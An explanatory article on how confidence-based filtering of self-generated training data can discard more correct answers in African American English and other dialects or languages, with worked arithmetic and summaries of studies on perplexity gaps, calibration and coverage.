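# Confidence-based filtering of training data and the loss of minority-dialect answers

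## How a model comes to choose its own training data

Confidence-based filtering is a way of choosing training data for a machine-learning model. A developer takes a pool of candidate examples, uses a model to compute a confidence score for each one, and keeps the examples that score high. The scoring model is often the one the developer then trains, or an earlier version of it. The method is cheap because nobody has to check the answers by hand, and it usually leaves a cleaner dataset. But if the model assigns lower confidence to correct answers in one variety of English than in another, the filter discards more of the correct answers in that variety, and the next model is trained without them.

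A school arithmetic problem shows how this can happen. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite problems from Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools, government and publishers favour. In one SAE problem, John is raising money for a school trip that costs 300 dollars. The school will cover half, and John has 50 dollars. How much is he missing? The AAE version begins "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip" and includes the question "How much money John be missin'". The answer to both versions is 100 dollars.

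Now suppose that a developer runs a model ten times on each version (the figures are invented, since Lin and colleagues published no confidence scores). Nine runs on the SAE version give the correct answer, 100, but only six on the AAE version do. The other four are wrong, some because they leave out the fact that the school pays half. The developer's rule doesn't mention dialect. It keeps a question and its most common answer when at least eight runs agree. The SAE example is therefore added to the training set and the AAE example is left out, even though the most common answer was right for both.

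Linguists regard the AAE version as written in a dialect, not as badly written SAE. A dialect is a variety of a language, shared by a region or community, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, and SAE is a dialect in this sense too. After a school board in Oakland, California, recognised the variety that many of its African American students spoke, the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and called the label "broken English" incorrect. For example, AAE speakers can leave out "is" where SAE speakers can shorten it to "'s", as in "she nice". They keep it where SAE speakers cannot shorten it, as at the end of "that's how nice she is", whereas a careless writer would drop it anywhere. *Social Dialects*, from ASHA, the American association of speech-language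 pathologists, adds that the varieties of English share most of their features and that not all Black people speak the Black variety.

### From scores to a training set

A model generates answers to a pool of questions, or scores existing texts. A rule uses the scores to select training data, and the developer trains the next model on that selection. The new model can then replace the old one, and the process repeats. Researchers call a model's answer a pseudo-label when training treats it as the truth. Self-training means training a model on its own pseudo-labels or on those of an earlier version.

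The simplest rule is a confidence cut-off. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) had one model write pairs of sentences, each with a label for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They kept a pair only if a separate classifier gave its label a probability above a threshold. They reported that the discarded pairs generally had ungrammatical text or wrong labels. However, they were not checking for dialect, and someone who mistakes African American English (AAE) grammar for bad grammar would also call discarded AAE text ungrammatical.

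*SemiScope* (2026), a method for security classification, lets an optimiser choose any confidence cut-off from 0.5 to 0.99. With two possible labels, a cut-off of 0.5 removes nothing, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5. A cut-off of 0.9 leaves a smaller but cleaner training set.

Other methods score examples instead of discarding those below a cutoff. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions alone and uses no human-written answers at any stage. The model generates five solutions to each question, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer. The same model then evaluates whether the reasoning is correct, and the probability it assigns to "true" becomes the reasoning score. The method scores the final answer in the same way and multiplies the two scores. Training then makes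 higher-scoring solutions more probable relative to lower-scoring ones, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point.

The method works, at least on the benchmarks tested. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, improved from 84.2% to 86.8% on grade-school maths and from 32.4% to 35.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen2.5 7B gained more on GPQA, rising from 30.6% to 37.5%. All the tests were in English, on models of at most 8 billion parameters, and none compared dialects. More importantly, Llama's confidence grew faster than its accuracy. On a set of school science questions, its average confidence in its own reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the accuracy of that reasoning rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%, so anyone who filtered data with the new model would be using inflated scores.

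Developers accept such risks because a model's wrong answers tend to carry less confidence than its right ones. Where that holds, dropping low-confidence answers removes a larger share of the errors than of the good examples. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) describes the model's own confidence score as potentially unstable and prone to overconfidence, and trains a separate checker to select the examples. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) instead relies more on the model, which also writes the questions. A question is kept only if the model reaches the same answer when it solves the question again without the context it used to write it. A second check discards questions that the student model already solves, as judged by agreement among its sampled answers. Because this check removes confident examples, a dialect question that draws mixed answers might pass it, provided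 it passed the first check.

### What counts as confidence

The word "confidence" covers three different measurements. Grimbly (2026) computed all three in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, using multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities can be used to measure its confidence. If John's problem came with four options and the model gave the letter for "100 dollars" a probability of 0.72, its confidence would be 0.72. Longer answers need some kind of average. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average of their negative logarithms is 0.34 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), equivalent to a typical token probability of about 0.71. This average is called the cross-entropy loss,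 and it is higher when the model finds the text less likely. The loss therefore depends on wording as well as content. Across the nine models in *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), it was on average 0.56 nats higher for AAE text than for SAE text with the same meaning.

Stated confidence is a number the model gives when prompted for one. For example, "100 dollars, 85% sure" gives 0.85. The weakness of this measure is that the number may hardly vary. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tried it with the older model gpt-4.1-mini on competition mathematics. Only 3 of 50 cases yielded a usable figure, and the figures were nearly constant, averaging 0.92.

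Agreement is the score from the opening example. The developer samples several answers to the same question and takes the share that match a given answer. For an answer $a$ to a question $x$, with samples $a_1$ to $a_N$:

$$C(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a = a_i]$$

If nine out of ten answers match, the confidence score is 0.9. Treating the most frequent answer as correct is called a majority vote. Phrasing doesn't affect the score when the answers are numbers or letters, but with free text, someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

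The same correct answer could therefore score 0.72 on token probability and 0.85 and 0.9 on the other two methods, and a cut-off of 0.8 would reject it only on token probability. The answer itself can also change with the method. Grimbly needed separate prompts for token probability and stated confidence, and on exam questions in the African languages the two prompts led to the same option only 73% of the time.

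### Calibrated, and still less confident

A score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual test sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

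This is the expected calibration error, and zero is perfect. A model can score zero and still be useless for filtering. Grimbly's example is a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its calibration is nearly flawless, but a filter can't use its confidence to choose between examples because they all score the same.

A filter needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A model that gives every answer 30% confidence gets 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

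By this measure the developers' premise holds on average, but confidence is least able to separate right answers from wrong ones on the material that the model handles worst. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports average AUROCs from about 0.63 to 0.94 for stated confidence, agreement and a combination of the two. On 50 questions from GPQA, a hard benchmark, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found only weak rank correlations with correctness: 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "true". Fifty questions are too few to rank the three, but none looks reliable. Grimbly's token-probability AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Some of that gap may arise because the questions are harder for a model in those languages, since AUROC also fell to 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the English questions.

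Filtering by confidence can remove more correct answers from one group than from another, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in Standard American English (SAE), all at 0.9 confidence, and 90 are right. It also gives 100 answers in African American English (AAE), all at 0.7 confidence, and 70 are right. The calibration error is zero in both groups, but a cut-off at 0.8 keeps every SAE answer, including the 10 wrong ones, and rejects every AAE answer, including the 70 correct ones.

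A calibrated score reflects how often the model is right on answers that look alike to it, so a correct answer gets a lower score when similar answers are often wrong. Across the models that Lin and colleagues tested in late 2024, the average pass rate was 59.7% in SAE and 52.9% in AAE, so calibrated confidence would have to average about seven points lower in AAE. Yang still found an accuracy gap with newer models, including GPT-5.5.

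In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a real example, though it concerns languages rather than dialects. They asked OpenAI's gpt-6-luna what a user wants who says "hey siri what's the time", in English and in translation. The model chose the right intent each time, with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. At a cut-off of 0.9, the software handles the English request and passes the others to a person. Yao and colleagues point out that lower confidence may be correct calibration in a language where the model makes more mistakes. Their cut-off is for a deployed system, where a person still answers the requests that fall below it, whereas a training filter with the same cut-off would drop those examples.

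### What a filter can throw away

The low score can have three causes, and each needs different evidence, so "correct answers from minority speakers" describes the loss too loosely.

Sometimes only the question is in dialect. The answer to John's problem, for example, is "100" in both versions. If the filter removes the version in African American English (AAE), the next model loses practice in understanding AAE. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) isolates this case by converting 2,850 multiple-choice questions from Standard American English (SAE) to AAE while instructing the models to explain their answers in SAE.

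Low confidence can come from an answer worded in dialect, whatever the question looked like. Filtering out such answers leaves the next model with fewer examples of how to write in African American English (AAE). *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examines reward models, which score responses so that developers can select or reinforce the better ones. Reward scores are not confidence scores, but developers can use them to select responses in much the same way. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", where the right response was a refusal, one reward model preferred the refusal in Standard American English (SAE) but preferred "1234" after the prompt and responses were machine-translated into AAE. Because both were translated, this example cannot show which change flipped the choice.

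A low score can also come from an answer's content. If an Australian writes in standard English that summer begins in December, the sentence is true in Sydney but not in Chicago, and a model trained mostly on American text may well give it a low score. Minority views can be scored low for their content too, though there may be no agreed correct answer against which to count false rejections. Rewriting such answers in SAE would not fix the problem, because dialect is not its cause. For the same reason, measurements on AAE text are weak evidence of how filters treat unusual opinions.

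Bias amplification means that a trained model shows a larger disparity between groups than the data or the model it started from, so these losses alone do not establish it. If a model answers 60% of SAE questions and 53% of AAE questions correctly, and its successor shows the same seven-point gap, the filter has reproduced an existing bias. Fewer AAE examples in the training set are a reason to expect a wider gap, but they do not prove one, because a model can learn arithmetic from SAE problems and apply it to AAE ones. Only a test of the successor can show whether the gap has widened. It can widen even when both groups' results improve, as it would if the successor scored 66% on SAE questions and 56% on AAE questions, a ten-point gap.

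## Why dialect text gets lower probability

A language model computes the probability of a text one token at a time. It takes the probability of the first token, multiplies it by the probability of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. For a text $y$ of $\ell$ tokens that follows a prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{\ell} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

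At every step the model divides a total probability of 1 among all the tokens in its vocabulary, so probability given to one wording is unavailable to the others. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that after "John" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.05, then "been" 0.1, then "raising" 0.01. Multiplied together, these give the three words a probability of 0.00005. In the AAE version, the model gives "been" 0.001 straight after "John" and then "raisin'" 0.001, for a probability of 0.000001. The AAE wording is fifty times less likely in this example, even though it is a word shorter and means the same thing.

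In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) show that when the question is which nation in North America is the most populous, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one. To correct for wording, they divided each option's probability by the probability of the same words after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. Still, the 25-point gain on OpenBookQA is hard to explain unless wording had been lowering the probability of many correct answers.

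Rare wording is a bigger problem for a confidence filter than for a multiple-choice test. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that synonyms can't change the option a model picks if the total probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the correct option has 0.6, the best wrong one has 0.1, and synonyms of the correct answer share the other 0.3. The gap is 0.5, so the model still picks the correct option. But a filter with a cut-off of 0.8 discards the example, even though the model put 0.9 on the correct answer and its synonyms combined.

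Models learn mostly from text in the standard variety, so dialect wordings tend to be rare in their training data. Dialect spelling also differs more from dictionary spelling. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, checked Twitter vocabulary against a list of 627,685 words. The list lacked 79.1% of the words most strongly associated with African American English (AAE), against 58.2% of those most strongly associated with white users. Grammar seems to matter too. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) hid phrases in matched AAE and mainstream English texts and measured how well models could predict them. The models generally did worse on AAE, and the largest gaps were in verb phrases, where AAE grammar often differs from that of mainstream English.

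### What half a nat does to a filter

Yang measured the gap on three sets of paired texts. The main one is ReDial, the benchmark for which Lin and colleagues hired AAE speakers. Yang rebuilt it as 1,200 pairs of problems in maths, logic, programming and planning. Another set pairs AAE tweets with human-written SAE versions. The third, MultiVALUE, uses grammar rules to convert SAE passages into five dialects. To check that the pairs kept their meaning, Yang scored the tweets and the MultiVALUE passages with a model that measures similarity of meaning. The MultiVALUE dialect versions scored above 0.98 against their SAE originals and the tweets scored 0.92, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41.

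Nine open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, then scored the ReDial problems. All nine gave the AAE versions a higher cross-entropy loss. The gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token and averaged about 0.56.

Because nats are logarithmic, the number looks smaller than it is:

$$e^{-0.56} \approx 0.57 \qquad\qquad e^{20 \times 0.56} = e^{11.2} \approx 73{,}000$$

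Each token of the AAE text gets, as a geometric mean, 57% of the probability that a token of the SAE text gets. Words such as "money" may lose almost nothing, while "fo'" loses a great deal. The per-token factors multiply, so over 20 tokens the AAE version is about 73,000 times less likely than the SAE version. This ratio would be about 12,000 with the smallest of the nine gaps and about 540,000 with the largest.

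A filter on total probability applies the whole 11.2-nat penalty to a 20-token AAE text. If an ordinary SAE token lowers the log probability by 2 nats (another invented figure), the penalty is equivalent to five or six extra tokens, so the filter would treat the text like an SAE text of 25 or 26 tokens. Such a filter is crude because it also discards long texts in every dialect. Most developers would divide by length first. The penalty is then 0.56 nats per token at any length, and a filter on the average can be much gentler. But a long AAE text is less likely than a short one to pass by luck, because averages over long texts vary less by chance.

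The 0.56 figure belongs to ReDial, whose problems are fairly formal. On the tweets the gap was nearly twice as large. Yang reports it as a ratio of perplexities, where perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A ratio of 2 means that a typical token gets half the probability it would get in SAE. Taking medians over a wider set of models, the ratio for AAE was 1.65 on ReDial and 2.89 on the tweets. MultiVALUE allows a comparison between dialects:

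| Dialect (text generated by rules) | Perplexity ratio to SAE | Typical token's share of its SAE probability | Number of tokens compared with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean English | 4.92 | 20% | lower |
| Indian English | 3.99 | 25% | lower |
| AAE | 3.13 | 32% | higher |
| Appalachian English | 2.10 | 48% | higher |
| Chicano English | 1.46 | 68% | higher |

Rules can put more dialect features into a sentence than a speaker would, so these ratios may be too high for real speech. The ranking is consistent with *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), which measured accuracy, not confidence, and also found the largest drop for Singaporean English. The paper attributes this to grammar that differs from SAE more than that of the other dialects it tested.

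Yang's comparison with damaged text matters more for filtering. Randomly replacing 5% of the characters in the SAE passages gave a ratio of 3.08, almost the same as the 3.13 for AAE. A perplexity cut-off that effectively removes garbled web text would therefore also remove AAE. But the model that scored similarity of meaning rated every dialect in MultiVALUE closer to the SAE original than any of the damaged versions.

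### The tokenizer is not enough to explain it

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, is a possible but doubtful cause, because the Indian and Singaporean texts in the table have fewer tokens than SAE and the lowest probabilities of all. It can split dialect spellings into more tokens. A common word like "building" may be a single token, whereas "buildin'" may become three: "build", "in" and an apostrophe. On the tweets, AAE needed 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE.

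Yang tested whether tokenization explained the accuracy gap between dialects by feeding the ReDial problems to the models one character at a time, so that "building" and "buildin'" both arrived as single letters. The gap widened in five of the nine models and narrowed in four, as would be expected by chance. Yang also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens, and found it higher on the AAE version in 93.0% of pairs with either tokenizer. Yang's introduction describes this entropy gap as narrower under the character tokenizer, but the results section reports no consistent narrowing. Even with character input, a simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal state with at least 86% accuracy in every model.

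The experiment compared entropy and accuracy, not the 0.56-nat loss itself. The models had also learned from ordinary tokens throughout training, so poor splitting of dialect words could have harmed them before the tokenizer was swapped. The test does, however, rule out closing the gap simply by changing how the text is split at scoring time.

The evidence that training text causes the gap is better for Arabic. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compared the length-normalised probabilities that five models gave to matching sentences in Modern Standard Arabic and in the speech of three Egyptian cities. Four models most often gave the standard version the highest probability. The exception was NileChat-4B, whose developers had trained it further on Egyptian Arabic.

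Even with extra Egyptian training text, models did not score all Egyptian dialects equally. Eida and colleagues took sentences in Sa'idi, a less prestigious Egyptian dialect, and replaced one feature at a time with its Cairene equivalent. In four of the models, including NileChat, the version with the Cairene feature was the most probable about 80% of the time, even though that feature was out of place in an otherwise Sa'idi sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was about 50%.

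They also made a version with a nonsense form in the same position. When the Cairene version had the highest probability, the Sa'idi version scored above the nonsense one about 90% of the time. The models therefore usually give Sa'idi forms a higher probability than nonsense, but that doesn't give a developer a safe cut-off, because a Sa'idi sentence about an unusual subject could easily score below a common sentence with a nonsense ending. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) lists word frequency, ambiguity, idiom and odd meaning among the things that affect the score, so low probability by itself can't show that a text is ungrammatical.

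The effect on accuracy was much smaller. In three models, changing a single feature from Cairene to Sa'idi changed accuracy on exam questions by −1.7 to +0.1 percentage points. Changing two or more features lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.9 points, and whether the loss was statistically significant depended on the model and the benchmark. The models therefore regularly gave Sa'idi lower probability but answered questions in it nearly as well. A filter that treats low probability as a sign of error would greatly overestimate how often the models get Sa'idi questions wrong.

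### Would the model learn anything from the missing text?

Losing the AAE or SAE version of a problem would hardly matter if training on either had the same effect on a model. Yang examined whether the effects differ by comparing the two versions' gradients. A text's gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, and training uses these numbers to adjust the parameters so that the text becomes more probable. Texts with similar gradients move the parameters in similar directions. Yang measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

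As training material, SAE problems were less similar on average to their own AAE versions (0.35) than to unrelated SAE problems (0.57). Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from. The result also suggests that if a filter removes the AAE version of a problem, the SAE version is a poor substitute.

The similarity measure clearly responds to unfamiliar spelling and word forms, whether or not they contain anything worth learning, so the AAE version's low similarity to the original doesn't make it useful. SAE text with 15% of its characters missing had a similarity of 0.36, practically the same as AAE, and few developers would expect a model to gain much from missing letters. SAE text with alternating capitals scored 0.29. Yang trained no models, so did not test how well one would do with the AAE texts put back.

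The loss gap may also differ on problems that models get right, which are the only ones relevant to false rejection. Yang found almost no correlation between gradient similarity and correct answers when pooling the nine models (−0.013), but individual models ranged from −0.13 to +0.19, and the calculation used gradients, not loss. The gap probably extends to correctly solved problems, because the AAE version had the higher perplexity in 96% of ReDial pairs, but comparing loss on those problems directly would be easy and more convincing.

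### Text that people write and answers that models write

The large gap is in the probability of the dialect text itself, so it will affect any developer who filters web pages, forum posts or questions by probability. In self-training, the developer often scores the model's own answer instead, and the evidence about those scores is different.

Yang gave the ReDial problems to instruction-tuned versions of the nine models and measured the cross-entropy of their answers. Switching the problem from SAE to AAE changed the cross-entropy by less than 0.03 nats per token, or about 3% of a typical token's probability, probably because the models answer both versions in much the same standard English. A filter on the average probability of the generated text would therefore keep answers to AAE and SAE problems at about the same rate.

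Accuracy fell by 3.09 percentage points on the AAE problems, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points when Yang added random character errors to the SAE problems or translated them into other languages. Larger models also lost accuracy in a separate test, where GPT-5.5, told to reason step by step, went from 91.1% to 88.0%. If the probability of the written answer stays the same while accuracy drops, the filter lets in more wrong answers to AAE problems. This is a different fault from discarding correct answers, and raising the cut-off wouldn't fix it.

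Yang also measured entropy at the point where the model states its answer and found a gap between the dialects, which stayed the same under the character tokenizer. Yang shows the gap in a chart but gives no numbers for it. The average can stay flat despite this gap because one token counts for very little in a long solution. Suppose the model writes 200 tokens and the probability of the answer token drops from 0.9 to 0.6. That token's loss rises by 0.41 nats, but the average over the whole solution rises by only 0.002. A filter with a cut-off of 0.8 on the answer token would reject the example, but the drop would barely affect the score in a filter that uses the average.

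How a developer filters self-generated data matters for dialect speakers, though the developer probably doesn't know it. Averaging confidence over the full solution hides most of the uncertainty about the answer. Scoring only the answer token exposes that uncertainty, along with any difference between dialects. Filtering the questions first, by their own probability, adds the 0.56-nat gap between dialects regardless of what happens to the answers.

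Models can also write in AAE, but their AAE differs from people's. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the output of three models with recorded interviews and tweets. The models used negative concord ("nobody said nothing") and habitual "be" ("she be working") less often than the interviewed speakers did, but Llama and Gemma used "ain't" more often. A model is likely to give higher probability to AAE it generated itself than to a person's AAE. Testing a filter on model-written AAE may therefore understate the gap that real speakers would face.

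### Confidence when only the wording changes

Few studies measure a model's confidence in its answers across dialects. More is known about rewording within standard English, where confidence stays fairly steady. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of computing confidence on eleven models and four sets of factual questions. They reworded the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidence when the answer kept its meaning. They also sampled ten answers to each question and compared the scores of those that meant the same.

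Each score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence, so 1 means perfectly steady. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the probability of the answer text scored 0.94 when the instruction changed and 0.92 when the wording of the answer changed. Stated confidence scored 0.99 and 1.00. A score of 0.92 implies a standard deviation of 0.08. If the spread is roughly normal, an answer with an average confidence of 0.85 would fall below a cut-off of 0.8 about a quarter of the time, purely because of how the model phrased it.

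These results provide little evidence about AAE, because the question never changed and all the rewordings were in standard English, a far milder change than "How much money John be missin'". A score may also stay steady because it doesn't depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues checked this by comparing answers that meant different things, where a good score should change. Stated confidence barely did, with a sensitivity of 0.03 on a scale where 0 means no response. Sensitivity was 0.17 for the probability of the answer text and 0.00 for a method that estimates from the question alone whether the model will know the answer.

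A confidence score can do well on standard metrics even if it ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a scorer that used only the difficulty of each question, and it had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, both good results. If such a scorer treated AAE questions as harder, it would lower the score of every answer to them, right or wrong. Stated confidence isn't obviously safer for groups the model serves badly. Grimbly found it no worse calibrated than token probability in English but clearly worse in African languages, where its calibration error was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probability.

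For AAE, the closest measurements come from Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, one in AAE and one in SAE with the same intent, from 1 to 5 on twelve traits such as intelligence and politeness. All three models rated the SAE tweets higher on the favourable traits. For Llama 3.1 8B, they also compared the probability of each rating between the two dialects. Low ratings on favourable traits were generally more probable for the AAE tweets. For instance, a politeness rating of 2 had an average log ratio of 0.62, which makes it about 1.9 times as probable for AAE.

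Kondapally and colleagues infer that a model might give two tweets the same intelligence rating but be more confident about the SAE one. The log ratios are weak support for this because they show which ratings a model favors, and a biased model can be certain that an AAE tweet deserves a 1. Tweets also have no correct politeness score, so nobody can say whether the filter would discard a right answer.

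The consistency of the models' repeated ratings is more useful because it resembles agreement, the confidence score that counts matching answers. All three models rated each tweet five times and were less consistent on AAE. DeepSeek-V3 repeated its intelligence rating for 71% of SAE tweets and 56% of AAE tweets. Llama repeated its determination rating for 21% of SAE tweets and 5% of AAE tweets. If agreement behaves the same way on questions with correct answers, an agreement filter would reject more AAE examples even though the model's answers contain no dialect.

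A model's confidence can be reliable on dialect text. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of labels and returns a probability for each. When identifying dialect features in Indian English, Jev had a calibration error of 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models compared and less than half Jev's own median of 0.157 on similar tasks. However, recognising features of Indian English is a different task from answering questions asked in it, and a well-calibrated confidence score can still be low.

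## How one threshold discards more correct answers from one group

How much a confidence filter shifts the mix of a training set depends on the share of correct answers it keeps from each group. A gap in average confidence makes these shares differ only if enough answers score near the cut-off. Suppose correct answers in SAE score about 0.99 and those in AAE about 0.95, with little spread. A cut-off of 0.9 keeps nearly all of both, while a cut-off of 0.97 keeps nearly all the SAE answers and discards nearly all the AAE ones.

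### The arithmetic of one round

Take all the correct examples in a pool. Group B supplies a share $\pi$ of them and group A supplies the rest. The filter keeps a fraction $a$ of A's correct examples and a fraction $b$ of B's. Out of $N$ correct examples, $\pi b N$ survive from B and $(1-\pi) a N$ from A, so B's share afterwards is

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi b}{\pi b + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

Dividing B's survivors by A's gives a form that is easier to think with:

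$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{b}{a}$$

If a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of group A's correct answers and $b$ of group B's, it multiplies the odds that a correct answer comes from B by $b/a$. Its effect therefore depends on the ratio of the retention rates rather than the difference between them. If the filter keeps 90% of A and 80% of B, B's share falls from 10% to 9.0%. If it keeps 20% of A and 10% of B, also a ten-point gap, B's share falls from 10% to 5.3%. A strict filter can thus greatly reduce a group's share even when the gap in retention rates looks modest in percentage points.

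In a study by Yao and colleagues, a confidence cut-off of 0.9 kept 72% of gpt-6-luna's correct English answers and 51% of its correct Swahili ones. At these rates, a hypothetical training pool of 900 correct English answers and 100 correct Swahili ones would shrink to 648 and 51, and Swahili's share would fall from 10% to 7.3%. Because the filter would discard 252 English answers and 49 Swahili ones, anyone who read through the discards would find mostly English and might easily conclude, wrongly, that the filter removed English answers at a higher rate.

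The formula starts with correct answers, but a developer starts with a raw pool that also includes wrong ones. If Swahili makes up 10% of all answers, and the model gets 78% right in English and 66% in Swahili, then Swahili makes up 8.6% of the correct answers before any filtering. The threshold lowers that share to 6.2%. In this example, lower accuracy accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the drop and the filter accounts for the other 2.4.

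Some developers weight examples by confidence instead of dropping the low scorers. The same formula works with the average weight of each group's correct examples, $\bar{w}_A$ and $\bar{w}_B$, in place of the retention rates:

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi\,\bar{w}_B}{\pi\,\bar{w}_B + (1-\pi)\,\bar{w}_A}$$

Here $\pi'$ is B's share of the total weight. A hard filter is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1, so the average weight is the retention rate.

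Reweighting often reduces a group's share of the data less than a cut-off does, but the size of the reduction depends on how steeply the weight rises with the score. Suppose every correct English answer scores 0.9 and every correct Swahili answer scores 0.75 (invented figures). A cut-off at 0.8 removes all the Swahili answers. If the weight is the score, a 10% Swahili share falls only to 8.5%. If a developer raises the score to the fourth power to favour confident examples more strongly, the share falls to 5.1%.

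### Fifty-one languages at a cut-off of 0.9

Yao and colleagues tested three services in October 2026: gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. Each takes a question with a fixed list of options and returns a probability for every option. The team sent each service the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages, 51,000 in total, from the MASSIVE dataset. For each request, the service had to choose the user's intent from a list of 59, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The answer passed if the top option had a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise went to a person. The team fixed the threshold and the main measure in writing before sending any requests.

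That measure, the paired handling gap, compares a request only with its own translation. For a language $L$, let $S_L$ be the set of requests that the model answers correctly both in English and in $L$, and let $H(u)$ be 1 if that version of request $u$ passes and 0 if it doesn't. The gap is

$$d_L = \frac{1}{|S_L|}\sum_{u \in S_L}\bigl(H_{\mathrm{en}}(u) - H_L(u)\bigr)$$

A gap of 10 points means that, on requests the model gets right either way, English passes ten percentage points more often.

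| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired handling gap, average of 50 languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Correct English answers that pass | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Correct Swahili answers that pass | 51% | 54% | 65% |
| Swahili's share after filtering, if it was 10% of correct answers | 7.3% | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| English lead in coverage with every language set to 75% correct | 8.5 points | 9.0 points | 6.9 points |

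English came out ahead in all 150 comparisons (50 languages on three services). On gpt-6-luna, the gap ranged from 2 points for Japanese to 37 for Javanese. The gap for Swahili was 25 points, larger than the 21-point difference between 72% and 51%. This is probably because the requests the model gets right in Swahili are easier, and English answers to those requests pass more often than usual.

Languages with more data and tools tended to have smaller gaps in coverage, but the gaps also depended on the model. Tamil trailed English by 39 points on Microsoft's service and by 13 and 11 on the other two services. Burmese trailed by 35, 10 and 13 points, respectively. A developer therefore can't assume that their model underrates the same groups as another model.

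Three familiar numbers are enough to work out how many correct answers a threshold rejects. Coverage is the share of cases that pass, and selective error is the error rate among them. Correct answers that pass therefore make up coverage × (1 − selective error) of all cases, and the remaining correct answers are the rejected ones:

$$P(\text{correct and deferred}) = \text{accuracy} - \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective error})$$

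For gpt-6-luna in English, the identity gives 0.78 − 0.59 × 0.949, or 22% of all requests. In Swahili it gives 0.66 − 0.36 × 0.942, or 32%. Dividing by accuracy gives false-rejection rates of 28% and 49%. The rate was higher still in Javanese, where only 272 of 1,000 requests passed and 22 of those were answered wrongly, so 250 of about 640 correct answers got through. If Javanese supplied 10% of the correct answers and English the rest, filtering would reduce the Javanese share to a little under 6%. Using the identity requires labeling a sample, but not checking every rejected answer.

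Expected calibration error, the usual test, did not reveal the coverage gaps on gpt-6-luna. It was within 1.8 points of English in every language, with no statistically detectable differences, while coverage was as much as 32 points lower than in English. On one of the other two services, calibration error was detectably higher than in English for one language, and coverage was detectably lower for 44. On the other, the counts were six and 47.

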